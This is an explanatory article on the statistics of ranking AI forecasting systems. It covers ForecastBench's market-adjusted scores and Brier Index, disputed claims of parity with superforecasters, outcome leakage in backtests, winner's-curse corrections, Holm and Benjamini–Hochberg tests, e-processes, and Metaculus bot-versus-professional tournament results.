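Here f is the forecast, o the outcome and m the market price on the day forecasts are due. If the market is at 80% and a forecaster says 90%, the adjusted score is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03 when the event happens and 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17 when it does not. Lower scores are better. This is the score difference from the paired test with the market as the opponent, so a forecaster who submits the market price gets zero. The forecaster cannot influence the subtracted term, so honest reporting remains the best strategy.

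Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty with the two-way model. It excludes models more than a year past their training cutoff from that estimate, presumably because a model's forecasts get worse as its knowledge ages, which the two-way model doesn't account for. The overall score weights the two kinds of question equally, so the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count as much as their 521 dataset questions.

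The market adjustment is neutral only if a forecaster's edge over the market is about the same on easy and hard questions. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 423,396 resolved forecasts and found that the edge varies with the market price. Compared with the market, the average forecaster does best when the price is near 50% and worst when it is near 0 or 100%. The gap between best and worst is 0.035 for the average forecaster but only 0.013 for the 90 strongest entries. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions moves their adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so this flaw barely affects the comparison with humans.

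The adjustment also assumes that market prices were as accurate in 2026 as in 2024, which is harder to check. It compares humans who forecast in 2024 with AI systems that forecast in 2026 by measuring both against the market. If prices became more accurate in between, an AI system that beat them by the same margin as the humans did would be the better forecaster, but the adjustment would rate the two as equal.

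The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested its method on simulated leaderboards where the true ranking was known. According to Dominus, the adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, against 0.64 for the raw Brier score. Two other relative scores had correlations of 0.81 and 0.78. The adjustment is clearly worth making. But even with a correlation of 0.91 across the whole field, forecasters ranked next to each other can be in the wrong order, and the disputes are mostly about adjacent forecasters at the top.

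New models wait 50 days before they join the main leaderboard, because Bastani and colleagues found that a reliable estimate takes about that long. Even then, only about 70% of the models in the top quarter on market questions stay there, according to the institute's analysis, as reported by Dominus. A preliminary board shows results sooner, but only for dataset questions. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that board. By mid-April three of them had slipped back, which Good Judgment attributed to noise in a small sample.

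### The Brier Index and its moving scale

The Brier Index is (1 − √Brier score) × 100. A forecaster who gave a probability of 70.6% to every event that happens and 29.4% to every event that doesn't would score 70.6. The index is not the percentage of questions answered correctly. If the forecaster gave 51% and 49% instead, every forecast would be on the right side of 50%, but the index would be 51.

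Because of the square root, the same improvement in Brier score adds more index points near the top of the scale. Improving the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.19 adds 1.1 points, while improving it from 0.10 to 0.09 adds 1.6. A trend that is linear in one measure is therefore curved in the other. When Kučinskas and colleagues switched to the index, their extrapolated date for AI parity with superforecasters moved from March to May 2027, although no forecast had changed.

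The index is not a proper score because of the square root. This hardly matters with many independent questions, but the index rewards exaggerated forecasts when outcomes depend on one another. Suppose 100 questions all depend on a single election, and a forecaster believes that one side has a 60% chance. Honest forecasts give an index of 60 or 40, with an expected value of 52. Forecasting 100% for that side throughout gives 100 or 0, with an expected value of 60, even though the expected Brier score is worse. Kučinskas and colleagues argue that ForecastBench covers enough subjects to avoid this problem.

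A less obvious problem is that index values from different dates are not comparable. Adjusted scores can be negative, and before taking the square root ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty of all resolved market questions. That average changes as more questions resolve. Dominus traced the effect on the superforecasters' index for market questions:

| Quantity | April 2026 | August 2026 |
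|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty of market questions | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Sum | 0.039 | 0.060 |
| Brier Index for market questions | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and their adjusted score has stayed the same. But their index fell 4.7 points in four months because the market's forecasts were less accurate on the newer questions. When this happens, the gaps between forecasters' indexes also shrink. The ranking on any one date doesn't change, because everyone's score shifts by the same constant.

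### The claim of parity with superforecasters

In April 2026 the superforecasters still scored significantly better on the leaderboard than all the leading AI systems. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for the leading system (from Cassi AI), 0.15 and 0.16 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

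With those figures, the test no longer detects a superforecaster lead. Showing that no important lead remains would require an equivalence test, and a rough calculation suggests that the data could not pass a strict one. On the April leaderboard the superforecasters' overall index was 70.9, with a 95% interval from 69.2 to 72.7, so its standard error was about 0.9 points. The error in each AI system's score adds to the uncertainty about the lead. A p-value of 0.14 corresponds to a lead of about 1.1 standard errors. The superforecasters' true lead could therefore be 2.7 points or more over the Google DeepMind system and about 2 points over Cassi's. In March, Kučinskas and colleagues had called a gap of 2.7 points "substantial" and equated it with a little over a year of AI progress.

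The institute also reported that Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI system to do so. Chance could easily explain this lead. By Dominus's figures, Cassi beats the market's Brier score by 0.0220 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173, a difference of 0.0047 with a standard error of about 0.012. The two share no questions, so comparing them question by question cannot reduce that error. More AI forecasts would not reduce it much either, because about half of the uncertainty comes from the humans' 57 questions.

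Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied that the race had "ended two years ago". Its main objection is that AI systems keep improving while the human scores come from one exercise in 2024. It adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas its client work uses teams. In April it had already complained about severe time pressure, and about developers being able to train for dataset questions whose format and sources are now public. It also points to evidence that some models copy the market prices in their prompts.

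Some of this is about what "superforecaster" should mean. The claim of parity is about the median forecast of a group whose members each answered many questions quickly, not about a practised team with time to deliberate. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post raised an objection in the model's favour, pointing out that the post compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than its individual members.

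The frozen baseline also creates a statistical problem. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so the two could be compared only through other models. On the dataset questions, each new generation of models lengthens this chain of comparisons. Superforecasters have also objected to the number of AI systems being tried. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who expected that, with enough systems, one would eventually beat the human score by chance.

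The institute had acknowledged several of these limits in its July post. It warned that the extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time, that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the overlapping confidence intervals fit parity better than AI superiority. It promised a fresh round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. On 19 November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. He had spoken to institute staff for the article but still cited the July post for ForecastBench.

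Better evidence on current humans comes from Metaculus, where professionals and bots answer the same questions over the same period, so no difficulty adjustment is needed. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (two-sided p = 0.935), down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals' "large margin" over the bots, which Good Judgment cited in its July reply, is now out of date. The people and questions differ from ForecastBench's, and a large p-value again does not prove equality. But the finding that the lead shrank does not depend on any chain of intermediate models, and it makes the institute's conclusion more plausible than the institute's own p-values do.

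### Leaked outcomes and unequal information

Waiting for events to happen takes months, so developers often backtest their systems. They ask about past events and try to restrict the system to what was known beforehand. When the restriction fails, the system in effect has access to some of the answers.

No significance test can distinguish a lead that comes from leaked outcomes from one that comes from skill. Suppose A and B are equally skilled, with an average Brier score of 0.15, but B has seen the outcomes of 5% of the questions and scores 0 on those. B's average is then better by 0.0075. If the score differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, the expected t-statistic is 1.1 with 200 questions and 3.4 with 2,000, so a larger sample makes B's false lead look more significant. Adjusting for question difficulty doesn't remove the lead either, because the leak helps only B.

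*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways answers can leak, including through the choice of questions. If a developer in 2025 backtests the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", a system that knows the year can rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary, and at least 10% of those in another were trivial for a similar reason.

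Web search is a bigger problem. Pages change after publication while keeping their original date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found later information in about a third of the pages that Google and DuckDuckGo returned with a date filter on. Search rankings can also reflect later events, even when the pages' dates are accurate. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, though it became world-famous only with the pandemic.

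Later information may also leak in through the model's own memory, because its training data can extend past the stated cutoff. One check is to compare scores on events before and after the cutoff, but *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that a difference can have other causes. A model may do better on events near its cutoff because its background knowledge is fresher, and the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. The analyst has to separate both effects from leakage, for instance by using the human crowd's forecasts to measure difficulty. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) instead has the model rewrite its answers using only evidence that passes a date check. The drop in accuracy on a task then indicates how much of the original accuracy came from later information.

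Audits that look for explicit leaks can miss most of the effect of leaked outcomes. Jenkins and Cardei had one model write briefings for other models. When the writer had access to the outcome but was told not to reveal it, the briefings raised the average probability on the correct answer from 52% to 69%. Without that access, its briefings raised the average only to 57%. An audit of the first set found explicit leakage in only 1.67% of cases. The writer may have selected evidence that favored the correct answer without stating the outcome, although Jenkins and Cardei also allow that the writer without access may have produced weaker briefings.

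Murphy's results show how hard it is to keep later information out of a backtest, even with care. He combined date-filtered search with a second model that screened the results, limited his data tools to earlier dates and blocked the pages that would reveal outcomes. A separate audit of one of the two rounds flagged 1.5% of the search results that got through, spread over 18% of the questions that involved a web search. His rivals' forecasts came from ForecastBench's live rounds, so they had no such exposure. BLF's lead of 2.4 points over Cassi is statistically significant, but it comes from comparing a backtest with live forecasts, and Murphy says that his evaluation does not establish live performance.

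The same doubt applies to earlier claims of human-level forecasting. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) called its system "indistinguishable from superforecasters" on ForecastBench questions that had already resolved. A later review, *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, considers such backtests inconclusive and calls for live tournaments. It also describes a comparison on 177 Metaculus questions in which the AI scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952 (lower is better). The AI's lead depended on a statistical correction applied only to its own probabilities. Without the correction, it scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd.

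An archive of pages saved before the forecast date avoids the problem of unreliable date filters. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) has every agent do its research in such an archive. This also gives the agents equal access to information, which live leaderboards do not ensure. For example, the market price in ForecastBench's prompts is ten days old by the time forecasts are due, and a system with web access can look up a newer one. Dominus calculates that the older price has a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. That 0.0076 improvement is larger than Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions.

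## Ranking many models and checking the ranking repeatedly

The paired test has a 5% false-alarm rate when the analyst picks two forecasters before seeing any scores and runs the test once. Leaderboard readers usually break both conditions, because they look at whichever of several dozen models is on top and look again each time the list changes.

### The best of fifty equal models

Suppose 50 models are equally good forecasters and answer the same 200 questions. As in the earlier examples, the score differences between any two of them have a standard deviation of 0.10. The luck specific to each model therefore has a standard error of 0.10/√(2 × 200) = 0.005 in its average score. The luckiest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.25 standard deviations from the mean. The top model's score is therefore better than its true skill by an expected

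2.25 × 0.005 = 0.011

Chance hurts the bottom model's score about as much as it helps the top model's, so the two are 0.022 apart on average. A paired test of that gap gives t = 3.2 and p = 0.0015. This p-value would be right for a pair chosen in advance, but the reader chose this pair out of 1,225 because its gap was the largest. About 61 of those pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance.

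| Equally good models | Inflation of the best score, 200 questions | Inflation of the best score, 800 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 50 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| 200 | 0.014 | 0.007 |

Adding models raises the inflation slowly. Halving it takes four times as many questions.

### The winner's curse on real leaderboards

Auction theorists call this effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's worth. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?* ("SOTA" means "state of the art"), estimate the effect for 14 AI benchmarks. They show that when several models tie for best, the winner's score is inflated on average by about δ/√N, where N is the number of tasks and δ depends on how many models are tied and how noisy their results are. In the example above, δ is 0.159.

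On a real leaderboard nobody knows which models are truly tied, so Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation with a bootstrap:

1. Draw m tasks at random from the N in the benchmark, allowing repeats, and keep every model's result on each.
2. Rank the models on the drawn tasks and note the winner.
3. Subtract the winner's score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat thousands of times, average the results and multiply by √(m/N), because smaller samples are noisier.

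Xu and colleagues draw m = N^0.9 tasks in each resample, which is 268 when N is 500. An ordinary bootstrap would set m equal to N and treat the observed gaps between models as real, although they are partly luck. The smaller resamples add noise, so closely matched models swap places more often, as equal models would.

The main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks. In a snapshot from February 2026, two of the 173 entries tied for first at 79.2%. The bootstrap estimate of the inflation is 0.9 points, which lowers both scores to 78.3%. Alternative resampling schemes gave 1.1 to 1.2 points. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples and the third-placed entry in 26.4%, so there is little reason to prefer any one of the three. The data do not settle the order within a leading group of 13 entries, based on intervals covering 80% of each entry's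 resampled ranks. The group grows to 24 with 95% intervals.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The median rise was 0.8 points, or four tasks. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a record only when their lead exceeds the estimated inflation from picking the best of many scores. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it isn't a significance test. The previous record was inflated in the same way, so some of the inflation cancels when one subtracts the old record from the new. Determining whether a new entry really beat the old one requires a paired test on the tasks they share, with a correction for the number of entries.

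The estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points across the 14 benchmarks and exceeded one point on seven. It was largest on a LiveBench test of instruction following with only 50 tasks, where 19 of 81 models share the leading group. Even on WildBench, which has 988 tasks and an inflation of only 0.09 points, the data could not separate the top two models.

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half, picked the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. The winner's score was too high by 2.38 points on average before the correction and off by 0.73 points after it. The correction works best when the models' scores are close, which is also when readers need it. It can subtract too much when one model is far ahead. In a simulation with two models, one of them ten points better, the true inflation was 0.008 points and the method subtracted 0.18.

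### Correcting for many comparisons

To find out which models differ, an analyst can run a paired test for each comparison of interest and count a difference as significant only if its p-value is smaller than usually required. Adjusting the top score does not identify these differences.

Holm's method sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/K, the next with 0.05/(K − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The chance of making any false claim across the K tests is then at most 5%, however the tests depend on one another.

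The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the expected share of false claims among all the claims made. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/K, the second with 0.05 × 2/K and so on, finds the last one that passes, and accepts it together with every smaller p-value. Suppose a developer compares a new model with five rivals:

| Rival | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
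|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, the developer would claim four differences. With Benjamini–Hochberg the developer would claim three, and with Holm two. Holm suits a claim such as "our model beats all its rivals", which a single error would make false. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening of many models, where a few errors do little harm. Its guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way, and comparisons among all pairs of models may not meet that condition.

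The five comparisons in the table are legitimate because the developer chose the new model before seeing the scores. If a reader picks the leader afterwards, the correction has to cover every pair that could have come out on top. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, so Holm's first threshold is 0.05/1,225, or about 0.00004. Over 200 questions, the gap between two models must reach about 0.029 to pass that threshold, compared with 0.014 for a single pair chosen in advance. Detecting a true gap of 0.010 with 80% power at that threshold takes about 2,440 independent questions instead of 785.

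### The model confidence set

Often a user only wants to know which models could still be the best, rather than how every pair compares. Hansen, Lunde and Nason designed the model confidence set (2011) for this purpose. It takes every model's score on every question and returns a list of models that, in large samples, contains the best one with a probability of at least 95%.

The procedure starts with all the models and tests the hypothesis that they are equally good. If the test rejects this, the analyst removes the worst model and repeats the test on the rest until it no longer rejects. One version of the test uses the largest t-statistic among all pairs of remaining models. A bootstrap estimates how large that statistic would get if the models were equally good, which accounts for the number of pairs.

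Suppose four models have average Brier scores of 0.150, 0.153, 0.158 and 0.180 over 200 questions, and the standard error of each difference is 0.0071. The largest gap gives t = 4.2. If the four models were equally good, the largest t-statistic would exceed about 2.6 only 5% of the time, so the analyst removes the fourth model. The largest gap among the other three gives t = 1.1, well below the threshold of about 2.3 for three models, so all three stay in the set.

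Repeating the test doesn't raise the chance of a false alarm, because in large samples the procedure removes the inferior models first and tests a true hypothesis only once, at the end. But staying in the set is weak evidence that a model is good, because with few questions almost every model stays in, including bad ones.

### Intervals for ranks

A rank interval is the range of leaderboard places a model could plausibly occupy. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build one from paired tests. For each model, they test whether each rival is better and whether it is worse, and apply Holm's method separately to the two sets of tests, at 2.5% each. If, out of 50 models, three are significantly better than a given model and 20 are significantly worse, that model's interval runs from 4th to 30th place.

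A common shortcut is to resample the questions, rank the models again each time and report the middle 95% of each model's ranks. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, when some models were tied, these intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals from paired tests. The shortcut fails because it treats chance gaps between models as real differences. Xu and colleagues drew smaller samples because of the same problem.

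The method ranked some models much more precisely than others when applied to votes by users of the chatbot site Arena. Of 45 models with more than 2,000 comparisons each, Gemini 2.5 Pro was alone in first place. OpenAI's o3, in second, could have been anywhere from 2nd to 7th, and GPT-4.1, listed 12th, anywhere from 9th to 20th. For about half the models, the intervals matched those that Arena publishes, and for others they were wider.

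Neuhof and Benjamini also looked at how much a model's rank varies between subjects. They compared 15 models on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The models fell into distinct groups in high-school macroeconomics, but the data could not separate any of them in abstract algebra. A second kind of interval predicts a model's rank on a new subject from its ranks on the old ones. As they set it up for MMLU, it guarantees only a 45% chance of containing the new rank, so it describes a model's typical range rather than a safe bound.

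Each rank interval has a 95% guarantee for a model chosen in advance. Neuhof and Benjamini note that this guarantee does not hold for a model picked because of its rank. A reader who looks only at the leader's interval needs a method that covers all the models at once.

### Checking every night

None of these corrections accounts for testing repeatedly as data accumulate. Suppose two forecasters are equally good, and an organiser reruns an ordinary test as questions resolve, planning to announce a winner as soon as p falls below 5%. The false-alarm rate is 5% with one test, but about 14% with five equally spaced tests, 19% with ten and 32% with fifty. If the organiser never stops testing, a false alarm is eventually certain. The rate rises because chance makes the running total of score differences drift up and down, and each test is another opportunity to catch it at an extreme.

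Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated a realistic case in which standard tests of forecasts at the 5% level gave false alarms up to 15% of the time. They suspect repeated checking is common and not always deliberate. Researchers often try a method on part of their data and continue only if the results look promising, which is also a form of repeated checking.

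### A test that works like a bet

An anytime-valid test allows unlimited checking. The usual construction is a betting game in which a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each question against the hypothesis being tested. The odds are set so that no bet has a positive expected profit if the hypothesis is true. In that case, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, no matter how many questions there are or when the analyst checks. An analyst who rejects the hypothesis only when the money reaches 20 units therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

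Statisticians call the gambler's running total an e-process. It starts at 1 and never becomes negative. If the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the analyst decides to stop. Large values are evidence against the hypothesis, and dividing 1 by the value when the analyst stops gives a valid but conservative p-value.

Henzi and Ziegel apply this idea to two forecasters. The hypothesis is that A is at least as good as B on every question, given what was known when they made their forecasts. On the Brier score, A has the better expected score whenever the true probability is on A's side of the midpoint between the two forecasts. The gambler therefore bets at the odds implied by the midpoint. If the gambler believes B, the best bet multiplies the money by

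(probability B gave to what happened) / (probability the midpoint gave to what happened)

For example:

| Question | A | B | Event happens? | Multiplier | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | Yes | 0.80/0.70 = 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | No | 0.80/0.65 = 1.23 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 70% | 90% | No | 0.10/0.20 = 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 40% | 10% | No | 0.90/0.75 = 1.20 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 50% | 90% | Yes | 0.90/0.70 = 1.29 | 1.09 |

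B came closer on four of the five questions, but its one bold mistake halved the money, and 1.09 is almost no evidence either way.

A test that can be checked at any time has less power than one planned for a fixed number of questions. Suppose A forecasts 60% and B forecasts 80% on every question, and B's probability is correct. A one-sided paired test planned for 99 questions would detect B's advantage 80% of the time. By question 99, the gambler's money would have reached 20 only a little over half the time. But the organiser can continue the betting test past question 99 without invalidating it, and can stop early when the evidence is strong.

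*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) extends the approach to checking whether a single forecaster is calibrated. In the paper's simulations, the tests had power competitive with that of existing tests that fix the sample size in advance.

### Better at some point, or better on average

When Henzi and Ziegel's test rejects the hypothesis that A is always at least as good as B, it shows only that B was better some of the time. Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, imagine a forecaster who is slightly better than a rival on Sundays and much worse on the other six days. A powerful test would correctly reject the claim that the rival is always at least as good, but a reader who took this to mean that the forecaster was better overall would pick the wrong one. Henzi and Ziegel recommend their test for comparing a new method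 with an established one, where the new method must at least be better in some situations.

Choe and Ramdas test the average instead. With d as A's score minus B's, their e-process against the hypothesis that A has been at least as good on average is

exp(λ × sum of d − ψ(λ) × V)

The number λ sets the size of the bets. V is the sum of the squared gaps between each difference and the average of the earlier ones, and ψ(λ) sets how much that variation reduces the money. The money grows only if B's lead is large compared with the noise. Since nobody knows the best λ in advance, the method spreads the initial money over many values.

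The same mathematics gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with one computed after each question. With 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true average difference up to that point. An ordinary 95% interval has that probability only at a single point fixed in advance, so in a long series of ordinary intervals, at least one is likely to miss the true average difference.

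Choe and Ramdas compared forecasts from the statistics site FiveThirtyEight with probabilities converted from Las Vegas bookmakers' closing odds for 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. At the end of the period, the confidence sequence put the bookmakers' average Brier score between 0.0006 and 0.0027 below FiveThirtyEight's. The e-process against the hypothesis that FiveThirtyEight was at least as good had reached 2,979, far above the 40 they require when testing in both directions.

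There is strong evidence that the bookmakers are ahead, but their lead is small. The central estimate is 0.0016, less than a fifth of their advantage over someone who says 50% before every game. The two forecasters would be interchangeable in most uses.

Baseball suits these methods because one result usually arrives before the next forecast. Leaderboard questions often overlap, with several open at once and some about the same event. Multiplying the results of five bets on one inflation figure would count one surprise five times. Henzi and Ziegel point out that the average of several e-values (the results of single bets) is still a valid e-value, however they depend on one another. If each of the five bets pays 1.2, an analyst can therefore multiply the money by the average, 1.2, but not by 1.2⁵, about 2.5. Long delays between forecast and outcome are harder to handle. Choe and Ramdas offer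 versions for delayed outcomes that have less statistical power, and describe building a better one as an open problem.

### Leaderboards that remain valid as they grow

A live leaderboard needs protection against both many comparisons and repeated checking. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines both protections in a method called BB-EDGE. The method uses repeated runs of a fixed benchmark, with every model answering every question in each run. It keeps two e-processes for each pair of models, one for each model's possible lead over the other. It then produces a diagram with an arrow from one model to another where the evidence supports a lead. Pairs without a connection remain undecided.

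The method decides when to draw an arrow by applying a version of Holm's correction to the e-processes. At the 5% level, an e-process must reach 20 plus the total amount by which the others fall short of 20. With ten models there are 90 possible directions, so the first arrow may need a value of almost 1,800. This threshold drops as evidence for other arrows builds up. The chance of ever drawing a false arrow, over all pairs and all runs, is at most 5%.

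Gao and colleagues prove that the gambler's bets also have to be proportional to each block's share of the benchmark. A block is a group of questions whose results may depend on one another, such as the turns of a conversation. Two models can have the same average while one is better at algebra and the other at geometry. If the gambler could bet more on algebra, the money would grow although neither model is better overall. An earlier anytime-valid method, which treats questions as a stream of independent draws, led to false claims in 57% of simulations with such uneven strengths.

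On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method ranked 41 of the 45 pairs among ten small open models after two runs. After 20 runs, it still could not rank three of the models against each other. Nine of the 20 single-run rankings differed from the 20-run ranking, but only in the order of those three. On ACEBench, which tests how well models use software tools, the two models with the highest scores remained tied.

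In simulations with ten models and 100 questions, Gao and colleagues counted the runs needed to establish which four models were best:

| Method, checked after every run | Runs needed on average | Simulations with any false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-tests with Holm's correction | 9.8 | 25% |
| BB-EDGE | 23.8 | 0% |

The method that stays reliable under repeated checking therefore needed more than twice as many runs. The zero in the last column suggests that it is stricter than its 5% limit requires. The t-tests made false claims only about other pairs and never named a wrong top four, so in this simulation they were adequate for a user who only wanted the four best models. That isn't guaranteed elsewhere. Users can also save runs by picking four candidates in a separate pilot and testing only those against the rest, which cut the main test to about 12 runs.

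The guarantee covers performance on the fixed set of questions, or what NIST calls benchmark accuracy. When organisers add questions, the method restarts the e-processes and uses part of the 5% error allowance for each new version.

This is a serious limitation for forecasters, because rerunning a model doesn't produce a new outcome for the event it forecast. A forecasting leaderboard would have to gather evidence from new questions, for instance with Choe and Ramdas's e-processes. In principle it could apply the same correction to them, because that correction is valid however the pairs depend on one another. But with 50 models there are 2,450 possible arrows, and the first could need an e-process value close to 49,000, far above the 2,979 that the bookmakers reached after ten seasons of baseball.

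## How often reported leads are noise

Most leaderboards publish averages and ranks without the paired differences needed to test whether a lead is noise, so nobody can calculate an overall noise rate. But some studies report tests, and others give enough detail for readers to run their own. The longest record comes from Metaculus tournaments between bots and professional forecasters.

### Bots against professionals

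Ten professionals answer some of the questions that the bots answer, and the bots can't see their forecasts. Since 2025 the bot team has consisted of the ten bots with the highest total scores on the remaining questions, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the shared ones. On a yes/no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team's head-to-head score is then

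100 × ln(b / p)

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. A negative score favours the professionals. If they gave the outcome 70%, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it 57%, and a score of −1.25 means that the bots gave it 69%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
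| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The first five intervals are Metaculus's own. The last is a calculation from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports.

The professionals led in all six seasons, and their lead was statistically significant in three (Q3 2024, Q1 2025 and Q2 2025). Metaculus warned at the time that the intervals for the first four seasons were too wide to show whether the bots were falling further behind, as they seemed to be, and that a true score of −15 throughout would fit the data. The published intervals support this. The four scores average −14.9 when weighted by precision, and if the true score had stayed the same, they would have varied at least this much about 31% of the time.

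The improvement of 18.8 points between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be luck. Its standard error is about 4.7, which gives a t of 4.0 and a p well below 0.001. The exact size of the improvement is less certain, because Q2 2025 was the bots' worst season and bad luck may have contributed to that. The improvement over the average of the first four seasons is about 14 points, with an interval from 8 to 20.

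A change in the types of question explains little of the improvement. The bots did worst on multiple-choice questions, which fell from 17 in the Q2 2025 comparison to 9 in spring 2026. But if the bots had kept their Q2 2025 score on each type, the spring mix would have moved their average only from −20.0 to about −18.4. They improved on all three types, from −14.8 to −2.5 on yes/no questions, from −32.9 to −5.0 on multiple-choice questions and from −23.2 to 3.5 on numeric ones. This doesn't mean that any single bot improved by 14 or 19 points, because the team was the best ten of 96 bots in Q2 2025 and the best ten of 173 in spring 2026, and developers had newer models to build on.

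The results do not establish that the two teams are equal, and Metaculus warns in its spring analysis against confusing the result with a tie. With 99 questions and that season's spread of scores, the test had 80% power only if the true gap was about 5 points or more. Detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions, or more than five years of tournaments at three a year. Pooling the two 2026 seasons gives an average gap of about −1.0, with a 90% interval from −3.6 to 1.6. An equivalence test on the pooled data would therefore pass with a margin of 4 points and fail with a margin of 3. Many users would not mind a 4-point gap, which is the difference between giving the outcome 70% and about 67%, but the margin has to be set before the results are in.

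There is also no evidence of a change between spring and summer 2026. The bots' score rose by 0.99 points, but Wilson gives a p-value of 0.784 for that change. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring one, but its standard error is larger (about 3.2 against 1.8), so the true score could lie in a wider range. Comparing the two seasons' p-values may also mislead readers, because the spring figure of 0.247 is one-sided. The two-sided equivalent is 0.49.

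Rankings of individuals exaggerate the bots' progress, because the scores are close enough for small changes to move a forecaster many places. In Q2 2025 all ten professionals finished above every bot, in spring 2026 nine did, and in summer four did. Another four points per question would have lifted the best bot of the spring from tenth to fifth, and its average had a margin of error of six points. The professionals' places also aren't independent evidence, because in the 2025 tournament, at least, they could see and discuss one another's forecasts.

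The result for the spring data also depends on the choice of test. The professionals had the better score on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. A sign test, which counts only who did better on each question, gives a p-value of about 0.01 in the professionals' favour, compared with 0.49 for the t-test. The t-test is the better choice for comparing expected scores, because the sign test ignores the size of each difference.

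### The order of the top ten bots

The spring bot tournament had 297 scored questions, three times as many as the comparison with professionals, but the order of its leaders is still weak evidence of which bots forecast better.

| Place | Bot | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GreeneiBot2 | 18.9 | 15.2 to 22.6 |
| 2 | Preseen-Atlas | 18.3 | 13.5 to 23.0 |
| 3 | SynapseSeer | 16.9 | 12.3 to 21.5 |
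| 4 | manticAI | 16.0 | 11.7 to 20.3 |
| 5 | Preseen-Chestnut | 18.3 | 11.9 to 24.6 |
| 6 | cassi | 14.2 | 10.3 to 18.1 |
| 7 | pgodzinai | 13.5 | 9.4 to 17.6 |
| 8 | CumulativeBot | 16.0 | 11.2 to 20.9 |
| 9 | mmBot | 13.2 | 9.2 to 17.2 |
| 10 | jonahSingerbot | 13.9 | 9.2 to 18.6 |

These are peer scores, which measure each bot against the rest of the field, and higher is better. All ten intervals contain 16. Rank also depends on how many questions a bot answered, because Metaculus ranks bots by total score to stop them from winning on a few lucky questions. Preseen-Chestnut had the same average as the second-placed bot, to one decimal place, but came fifth because it answered only about 228 questions.

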